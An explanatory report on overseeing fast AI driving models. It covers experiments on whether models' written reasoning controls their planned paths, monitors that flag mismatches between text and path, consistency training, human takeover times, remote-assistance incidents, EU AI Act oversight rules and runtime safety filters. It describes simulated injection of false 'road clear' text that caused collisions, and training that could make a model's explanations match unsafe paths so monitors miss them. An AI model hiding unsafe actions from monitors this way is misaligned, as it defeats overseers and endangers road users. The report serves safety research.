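Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 in *VLADriveBench*. They put the model on an empty road in CARLA, a driving simulator, and replaced its reasoning at every step with a sentence about stopping for a stationary car. This shortened the planned path for the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 meters. After 5.9 seconds of driving, the car had covered 20.1 meters less than it did with its own reasoning. A sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened the planned path slightly. Putting the model's own text through the same procedure left the planned path unchanged.

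ORION also reacted to new text, but not to its meaning. Sentences about a pedestrian blocking the road made it drive faster. One of its own earlier texts shortened the planned path by 0.44 meters, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters. The word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 meters.

Yet ORION's text agreed with its driving better than Alpamayo's did. Depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving along 74% to 100% of the road. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure fell to 13% at medium range from a stopped car, because Alpamayo had braked early and was already crawling but kept writing that it should slow down. ORION shows that words and actions can agree most of the time without one controlling the other. The same may be true of TacitVLA, though its rate of agreement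 could be quite different.

The KAIST and Uber studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the meaning of the system's text affects what Alpamayo 1.5 does but not what ORION does. They differ on how strong the effect is, and several differences in method could explain that.

One difference is the scale. Blanking the cameras is a drastic intervention, so an edit with 19.46% of its effect can still matter on the road. That edit moved the end of the path by 2.1 meters, more than half the width of a typical lane. Another difference is what the cameras showed. On Uber's empty road, little in the images conflicted with an order to brake, whereas KAIST used recorded traffic in which the images often contradicted the edited text. Alpamayo was also trained on real footage, so simulated images are unfamiliar to it, which probably makes it rely more on the text. Nguyen and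 colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits. They also let the effects build up over several seconds of driving, while KAIST compared single plans.

The Uber tests measured only speed and distance, while KAIST's coin-toss result concerns left and right, which are harder to measure. KAIST judged direction by the side on which the path ended and mentions no correction for bends in the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how a bend can make a path seem to contradict what the model wrote. In one scene, where the road bent right, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. Its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's original heading, but within the lane the car moved left, from 0.96 meters right of center to 0.54 meters left of it.

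AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 meters apart, which is too far to miss from either viewpoint. But a nudge of a meter or two is easy to miss on a bend, and a car may nudge around a truck and return to the middle of the lane before the path ends. The score of 71 out of 155 therefore probably understates how often Alpamayo 1.5 does what it writes, though only a recount that uses the lanes would show by how much.

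If a model's stated reasoning affects how it drives, false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and kept feeding Alpamayo 1.5 text stating that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. When it used its own reasoning, it stopped every time. It always stopped for a car filling the lane, whatever the text. Luo and colleagues had warned of this danger. ORION avoids it, but its text is a poor explanation of its driving.

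### Using the sentence to check the path

Software can compare what a model writes with the path it plans and raise an alarm if they differ. This requires only that the two normally agree, so it could work even if the text doesn't affect the plan.

Yu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, tested the idea on Alpamayo 1.5. Their dataset, DriveAlignBench, contains 150 pairs of a sentence and a path from simulated versions of real drives. People first judged each sentence without looking at the path. They rejected 50 of the 150 sentences as unreliable, 43 of them at least partly because the images did not support a claim, such as that a vehicle was "ahead" when it was in the next lane. They judged 40 of the 52 sentences about following another car to be reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

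People then compared each of the 100 reliable sentences with its path, and 26 paths did not match. Seven of those 26 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, though the percentages are rough because only nine paths were unsafe. One person labeled most of the pairs. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rates do not describe ordinary driving.

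The best of their monitors, which they call lane-aware, works as follows:

1. It looks up the possible routes from the car's position on a detailed map and picks the one closest to the planned path.
2. It converts the path into distances left or right of the center of that lane.
3. A judge, usually a language model, reads the sentence and these figures and scores the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

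For the truck sentence, the judge might see the car move from the center of the lane to 0.8 meters right of center and accept the pair even if the road curves left.

The researchers rate each monitor with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed mismatches and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, missed 5 and raised 4 false alarms, for an F1 score of 42 / 51 = 0.82. The table compares four judges, and its last two columns refer to the lane-aware monitor.

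| Judge | F1, path measured from the car | F1, lane-aware | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 18 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every judge, and a small model with it did better than Opus 5.5 without it. With lane data, all four judges flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths. In the other two, the car did what the model had written, so no check for agreement between the text and the path can catch them. Even Opus 5.5 flagged a fifth of the safe paths, largely because many mismatches are harmless.

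### Whether the check meets the deadline

The model in these tests produces a new path every 100 milliseconds. Judges that reason in text before answering take far too long. Jev, a commercial model, returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Its median time was 102 milliseconds, including the trip to a remote server, and 5% of its checks took longer than about 156 milliseconds. These times exclude preparing the lane data. A simple program that matches phrases to maneuvers takes 2 milliseconds, but its F1 score was only 0.38.

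At 30 meters per second, the car would travel another 3 meters if it had to wait for Jev before following each path. The check could instead run while the car starts down the path. Each path covers 6.4 seconds, so most of a bad maneuver would remain when the alarm came. That might be soon enough to correct a gradual drift toward the curb, but not a sudden swerve.

False alarms are the bigger obstacle. Jev flagged 38 of 91 safe paths, or 42%. At ten checks a second, that would be about four false alarms every second in scenes like these, too many for a car to brake for each one. Using the Qwen judge, Yu and colleagues tried waiting for two alarms in a row. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

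A system could also use Jev only when Jev is confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on general text-judging tasks. On several of them, Jev did worse than a leading language model mainly when its verdicts were uncertain. Sending those verdicts to a stronger judge preserved 99% of the leading model's accuracy at lower cost. A car cannot wait several seconds for a second verdict, so it would have to respond to uncertainty immediately, such as by slowing down.

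The monitor also cannot check whether the sentence is accurate. In the tests, people had already removed the pairs with unreliable sentences. By Yu and colleagues' counts, those 50 pairs included 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the dataset, so a real car would need a second check on the sentence itself.

### Correcting the sentence

Karnik, Lee and colleagues built such a check, called TRUST, and also used it to correct the reasoning (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026). TRUST is a separate model that uses the camera images and the text so far to estimate how likely the finished reasoning is to be correct. If the estimate is low, TRUST makes the driving model more likely to choose words that lead to a correct sentence. With TRUST, the share of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning that a language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

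Driving also improved on 300 simulated scenes that Alpamayo 1.5 had handled badly, where the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 scenes, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which may be chance. TRUST adds about 81% to the computing time, and a step takes about 2.3 seconds on an H100, so it is far from ready for use in a moving car.

The same method did not help DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, complete more tasks. TRUST raised the accuracy of the model's claims about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task completion rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved that way in only 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Some of that mismatch may be timing, since a robot can mention a grasp before its hand reaches the object. But in a further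 test of 100 tasks, it succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with no reasoning, differences small enough to be chance. An overseer could therefore make this robot's text much more accurate and still learn very little about its next movement.

For Alpamayo 1.5, the text does matter, but following it fully isn't always best. The model computes a path in several rounds of small adjustments. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, computed each adjustment twice, with and without the reasoning, and combined the results:

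adjustment = without + w × (with − without)

At w = 0 the reasoning text has no influence, at w = 1 the model works as usual, and higher values exaggerate the text's influence. In 300 simulated scenes, the car caused 21 collisions at w = 0, 13 at w = 1 and 10 at w = 0.5. A small controller that chose a new w in each round reduced this to 7. Each scene ran only once per setting, so the smaller differences may not recur in repeated runs. The higher collision count at w = 0 also doesn't show that a driving model needs text, because Alpamayo 1.5, unlike TacitVLA, learned to use the text when computing its path.

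### Training for better reasons

Developers can also train models to write better explanations, but a model that reasons well about a scene may not drive accordingly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about cause and effect in traffic, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The share of questions a model answered correctly did not correlate with the accuracy of its planned paths.

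A more direct approach is to reward a model when its words and path agree. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a training stage meant to strengthen its model's reasoning and align it with the output. Yu and colleagues reconstructed the consistency check from the published description. The check converts both the sentence and the path into labels from a fixed list and compares them. Their version caught only 9 of 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. If the original makes similar errors, it sometimes rewards a mismatch and withholds the reward for a match.

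Training may still have made the text more influential. In the Uber tests, the sentence about a stationary car shortened Alpamayo 1.5's path about six times as much as Alpamayo-R1's. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which Alpamayo 1.5 received and the released version of Alpamayo-R1 did not. They also note that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so the cause isn't certain.

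Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its path is too weak a goal. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving but need not be faithful. In 200 scenes, they found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

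Their alternative is Pinocchio, a small model that checks each link in an explanation. The driving model has to write a scene description, a justification and a maneuver before its path. For the truck, Pinocchio would check whether:

1. the images support the description of the truck;
2. the description supports the justification that the truck blocks the left side;
3. the justification supports the maneuver, a nudge to the right;
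4. the path carries out that maneuver;
5. the path also fits the justification directly.

Pinocchio gives each of five links a probability of being consistent, and the driving model's reward includes the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If every link has a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one drops to 0.1, the sum falls to about −2.7, so a single inconsistent link can lower the reward substantially.

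On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of explanations passed all five checks after this training, compared with 43.4% after training only for accurate paths. The average path error was about 4% larger. With a different reward, which compared the model's reasoning with an expert's, 57.5% passed. Google's Gemini provided the judgments used to train Pinocchio and also graded the final results. People agreed with Gemini in most cases, but some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

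A harder test used 66 scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasoning and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

NVIDIA calibrated its reasoning judge, AlpaJudge, against human ratings. It used AlpaJudge to evaluate explanations, choose training examples and provide rewards while developing Alpamayo 2 Edge. AlpaJudge can help a small model retain good reasoning, but a good score for an explanation does not show that the driving path depends on that explanation.

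Pinocchio has the same limitation. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write an explanation that is perfectly consistent with its path while computing the path in some other way. A model rewarded for consistency can improve its score by changing the path to match the explanation or by changing the explanation to match the path. Changing the explanation would still help someone who only wants to know what the car will do next, but it could weaken monitors like the one from Virginia, which rely on a mismatch between unsafe paths and the text. If training taught the model to describe an unsafe path correctly, the path would be just as dangerous, but the monitor would not flag it.

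Developers could check for this by repeating the KAIST edits after each round of training. If the explanations passed more checks but rewriting them changed the car's path no more than before, the training would have improved the text without increasing its effect on the driving.

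## What people can supervise when decisions take milliseconds

A fast system's written reasons may be late, missing or wrong, so companies and lawmakers often turn to a human supervisor instead. The supervisor can approve each action before the system takes it, or watch the system and stop it when something goes wrong. A third option is to decide beforehand what the system should aim for, what it must never do, and where and when it may run.

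If a person must approve each decision, the system has to wait for them before it can act. Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model from the last section, plans a new path every 100 milliseconds. If a person needed two seconds to review each path, the operator would need 20 reviewers per car to keep up, and every path would still arrive two seconds late no matter how many reviewers it hired.

A watcher adds no delay but has to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out before the harm happens. The table shows what each role can achieve under the three kinds of deadline.

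| Role | Physical: a car nearing an obstacle | Competitive: software reacting to a price | Adversarial: an intruder in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Too slow | Too slow | Possible only if someone is already at the screen |
| Watching and stopping | Works if the danger builds over many seconds | Stops later orders but not the one just sent | Can halt or reverse a mistaken response |
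| Setting goals and limits beforehand | Works | Works | Works, for example by authorizing software to isolate infected machines |

### How long people need to take over a car

The best measurements of how fast people step in come from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants and defines takeover time as the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

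The studies reported average times for 520 experimental conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. At 30 meters per second, a car covers 82 meters in that time. The car in the first section's example needed 64 meters to stop, so it would hit the obstacle before an average driver touched the brake. In the most urgent situations, the mean was still 2.25 seconds, during which the car would travel about 68 meters.

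The average time that groups of drivers needed to take over from the automation ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these group averages do, and groups that were slower on average also varied more internally. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some people took much longer than the averages suggest, and that the collisions are among these outliers. A carmaker that designed for the average driver would therefore miss the cases that end in collisions.

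Some studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what speeds drivers up or slows them down:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning | −1.41 s |

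The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. At 30 meters per second, a driver holding a device travels about 40 meters farther before responding, and looking at a fixed screen adds far less. Real emergencies may go worse than the experiments, because drivers improve with practice and most would be facing their first emergency. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car.

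Drivers don't always take over as fast as they can. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues include, drivers who got a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry. In another, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. But a driver who has touched the controls may not yet be driving well. An earlier review found that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds' notice to take over successfully. Another suggested 10 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 300 meters.

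### Watching a system that rarely fails

The car warned most of these drivers, but people supervising an AI system often get no warning, because a system can't warn anyone about a failure it doesn't detect. Only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions without a warning. A driver who never notices a failure has no takeover time, so the averages are weak evidence of how often people miss failures.

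People who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails, and they trust it more when it works well. Making a system more reliable therefore makes it harder to supervise. Suppose a system needs a person to step in once every 1,000 hours. Someone who watches it for eight hours a day will see about one failure every 125 shifts, or one every six months, and may then have two seconds to respond.

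In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, but the software did not classify her as a pedestrian and gave no warning in time. An attentive driver could probably have braked. Uber had put the driver in the car for exactly this kind of failure, but had given them almost nothing to do the rest of the time.

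### Helping a car that can wait

Operators of driverless vehicles have largely stopped monitoring them continuously. Instead, a vehicle signals for help when it needs it, but does not rely on the answer to stay safe. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to remain safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the largest US robotaxi service had about 70 people on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. A car sends a question to whoever is free, and that person replies with an answer or a suggestion, which the car may reject. The staff do not monitor particular cars. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US center, or 250 milliseconds if the center is abroad, not including the time a person needs to read the question.

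In a letter to Senator Edward Markey the same month, Waymo wrote that a remote person may check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle, while the car handles steering, braking and avoiding collisions by itself. The person answers the car's questions in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. Waymo reports that the car resolves most of these questions before the answer comes. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over.

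In a crash in Santa Monica, California, the car reacted by itself and a person stepped in afterward. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. A human remote assistant called the emergency services and then directed the car to the curb.

Companies allow direct remote control only at very low speeds, if at all. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. With a quarter-second delay, a car at that speed would move about 1.1 meters before responding, compared with 7.5 meters at 30 meters per second (about 67 miles per hour).

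But having time doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

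*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The objection is a good one, but it applies more to advice the car cannot check for itself. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. In Austin, the car asked about the very thing it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey's staff also ask whether a slow connection contributed, but the car was standing still, so a few hundred milliseconds would hardly have mattered unless the images were badly out of date.

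Remote help also slows down when too many cars need it at once. If 300 cars sent requests at the same moment and each of the 70 assistants took 10 seconds per answer, the last cars would wait 50 seconds. Similar delays occurred in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that the surge of requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

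Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo found that approval had become a bottleneck, so it reduced the need for approval by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

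The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
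- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators did not extend this rule to other systems, so a system can still be lawful even if it acts faster than any person could.

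A stop button clearly meets the last duty, to be able to stop the system, if the halt is safe. A car on a freeway, for example, has to reach the shoulder before it stops. The button helps much less with the duty to override or reverse an output, because a collision is over before anyone can press it. The operator of a very fast system could meet that duty mainly by deciding not to use the system in some situations, such as thick fog.

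Limits set in advance can also contribute to human oversight. Article 14 lets the company that develops a system build oversight measures into it before sale. Recital 73, part of the explanatory text that guides how courts read the Act, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but the same sentence says the system should also respond to its human operator. Limits alone would therefore probably not be enough, but they could be if combined with monitoring, trained staff and a working stop button.

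It is unclear how a company would prove this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that standards for testing human oversight are still in development. Until they exist, a company could document that it has a stop button without showing that anyone would press it in time.

As of December 2026, none of the Article 14 duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A company that puts a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

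Some related duties already apply, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a system. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, and the law firm Cobalt notes that separate transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

Even after 2028, Article 14 will not directly cover many of the fastest systems. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, and Annex III does not list trading software. The July 2026 amendment also moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For fast systems, Article 14 may matter most as a template for each industry's rules.

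### Who gets the blame and who has control

Critics of nominal supervision argue that it mostly gives companies someone to blame. In the Uber case, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. After the Austin incident, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant gave a wrong answer, but Waymo had also built a car that could not detect whether the bus's signals were active, and a procedure that relied on one person's reply.

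Blaming the supervisor is fair only if that person had the time, the information and the authority to prevent the harm. The assistant in Austin had time, but the NTSB's account doesn't establish what the assistant could see. In Santa Monica, the car's request for help could not have arrived early enough to matter, so it would be unreasonable to blame the remote assistant for the collision. The same goes for a trader whose software sends an order in 10 microseconds, unless the trader clicked past a warning before starting the software. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That makes the company that designed the combination responsible.

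A counterargument is that people still govern fast systems through slower decisions. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's managers paused the service and told the cars to park. This prevented further trouble at every dark intersection without requiring the managers to judge any single maneuver. Regulators similarly control where the cars drive. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved more of the San Francisco Peninsula for driverless service, Waymo asked a second state agency to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area.

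This is real control, and it suits millisecond decisions better than having a person ready to press a button. It is also imprecise, because managers can take every car off the road in a power cut but cannot identify the one car that is about to misjudge a bus. They also tend to act after the trouble has begun, as Waymo did in San Francisco.

Such decisions also depend on good information. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests for help is not very informative, because the cars resolve most of them alone. But a regulator deciding whether to let a fleet double in size would need to know how many requests a person has to resolve, and how quickly that number rises when traffic lights go out.

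## Limits and fallback plans fixed in advance

When people cannot supervise each decision, they can commit in advance to a plan for what a system may do and what should happen if something goes wrong. Engineers can test the plan before it is used and sometimes prove it correct, so only a quick check is needed during each decision.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic voice warning told the pilot to pull up, and the instructor, flying nearby, shouted the same order over the radio three times. Around the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the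 dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had chosen that maneuver years earlier, so during the dive the software only had to calculate the latest moment to start it.

### Four kinds of plan

Precommitted plans differ in how far ahead they look and how much they leave to the moment:

- A limit on single actions blocks any action beyond a fixed bound, such as too sharp a turn of the wheel or too large an order to buy shares.
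- A safety envelope restricts the situations a system may get into, now and later. A robot might have to stay far enough from people that it can always stop in time.
- A stored contingency plan is a prepared response to a recognized event, such as pulling over when a camera fails or isolating a computer that shows signs of infection.
- A fallback controller is a simpler program that takes over and keeps steering, braking or flying until the danger has passed.

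A limit on single actions is the easiest to check, but a series of permitted actions can still end badly. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule against collisions, but no action can save it. An envelope has to exclude that state and every other state from which a crash is already certain. For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, this means:

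distance ≥ v² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed and b is how hard it can brake. At 30 meters per second and 7 meters per second squared, the distance is 64.3 meters.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often want to use a controller they cannot verify, such as a neural network, because it performs better than any they can verify. The Simplex architecture lets them do so by adding simpler parts around it. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The untrusted controller proposes actions, a verified controller is ready to take over, and switching logic decides which one has control.

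Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second, 70 meters from an obstacle, and the switching logic runs every 100 milliseconds:

1. The learned driver proposes to hold its speed.
2. The switching logic calculates that the car would then be 67 meters away.
3. The verified controller could still stop from there, since it needs 64.3 meters, so the proposal goes through.
4. In the next cycle, the learned driver again proposes to hold its speed, which would bring the car to 64 meters.
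5. That is too close, so the switching logic rejects the proposal. The verified controller brakes from 67 meters and stops with almost 3 meters to spare.

The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. If the logic had let the last proposal through and braked at 64 meters, the car would have hit the obstacle at about 2 meters per second. Less frequent checks need wider margins because the car travels farther between them. Logic that ran only once a second would have to brake at any distance under 94 meters, since the car covers 30 meters in that time.

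The proof of safety does not depend on how the learned driver works. It gets no harder as the model grows, and engineers do not have to repeat it when the model changes. Testing has neither advantage. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that changing a single line of planning code would mean starting the test again. The three work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and were arguing for their own alternative, but their arithmetic is correct. Models do change often. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists three generations of Alpamayo released by August 2026, the first announced that January. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that a fallback should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace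 it.

The switching logic can check whether recovery is possible in two ways. Engineers can compute the full set of recoverable states in advance, so the logic only has to look up the current state. This is often impractical for complicated machines, and the set they manage to compute may be much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the logic can simulate the fallback maneuver in every cycle and check that it ends somewhere safe. This takes more computing, and small errors in the model matter more the further ahead the simulation runs.

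The logic also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it does this as soon as the car is barely safe again, control may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Auto GCAS holds its maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other systems hand control back only after a person resets them.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex accepts an action or replaces it completely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require the system always to have an action available that satisfies

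dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The system may then approach the edge quickly when far away, must slow down as it gets closer, and may not move outward once it reaches the edge.

Take a warehouse cart that rolls straight toward a wall, with a learned controller that sets its speed v. Let h be the distance to a line the cart must not cross. Since h shrinks at speed v, dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes −v ≥ −γh, or

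v ≤ γh

With γ = 0.5 per second, the cart may move at up to 2 meters per second when it is 4 meters from the line, and at up to 1 meter per second when it is 2 meters away. If the learned controller outputs 1.5 meters per second at 2 meters, the filter reduces that to 1. If it outputs 0.8, the filter leaves the speed unchanged. In general, the filter selects the permitted action closest to the controller's output. For the cart this takes a single comparison, while more complicated machines solve a small optimization problem in each cycle. If a sensor error carries the cart over the line, h becomes negative and the same rule makes the cart back up.

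The example assumes that the cart can change speed instantly, which a car cannot do. With the same γ, a car 40 meters from the line could travel at 20 meters per second, but the permitted speed would then start falling by 10 meters per second every second. Brakes that can slow the car by only 7 meters per second every second could not keep up. Engineers have to include the limits of the brakes in h, or the condition's safety guarantee will not hold for the car.

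### What thinking time costs on the road

A wall stays where it is, but a car ahead may brake at any moment. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because one boxed in on a freeway can do nothing about a neighbor that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a different goal: a car should never cause a crash, provided that other drivers behave within stated limits. They call their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

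gap = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or more, while the front car brakes at b_f or less. If the formula gives a negative result, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour), with a = 3, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 meters per second squared. For response times of 0.2 seconds and 1 second, the gaps in meters are:

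4 + 0.06 + 53.05 − 25 = 32.1

20 + 1.5 + 66.13 − 25 = 62.6

The extra 0.8 seconds adds 30.5 meters to the required gap, although a car at 20 meters per second covers only 16 meters in that time. The rest is needed because the formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car speeds up until it responds and then has to brake from a higher speed.

The formula quantifies the downside of visible reasoning. The table starts with a basic response time of 0.2 seconds and adds the times for the 40-token sentence and the 200-millisecond monitor from the first section.

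| Before the car brakes | Response time | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and braking only | 0.2 s | 32 m |
| The model also writes a 40-token sentence | 0.6 s | 47 m |
| A monitor also checks the sentence | 0.8 s | 55 m |

A slower response also affects other road users because it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 meters long and keeps the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,900 cars an hour with a 0.2-second response and about 1,100 with a 1-second response.

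Visible reasoning lengthens a car's stopping distance only if it delays emergency braking. If a separate fast controller can brake within 0.2 seconds, the driving model can write out its reasoning for a full second and the car still needs only 32 meters to stop. This is the strongest reason to combine visible reasoning with a fallback controller, because the braking deadline then no longer limits how long the model can think about everything else.

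When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If the gap was safe at first, this response always prevents a rear-end collision, as long as the assumptions hold. The car can calculate its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the check quick in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for moving systems, to prove that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel, and carried the proof over to code that can run in a simulator. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) values RSS for breaking safety down into conditions that people can check, but treats a proof for a complete driving system as a future goal.

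### A conventional driver beside a learned one

The current Mercedes-Benz CLA has two driving systems. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes an AI system that turns sensor input into a driving path, and a "parallel classical safety stack" of conventional software that runs beside it. NVIDIA uses its Alpamayo model in the AI system and describes the conventional software as safety-certified. A person still has to supervise the car.

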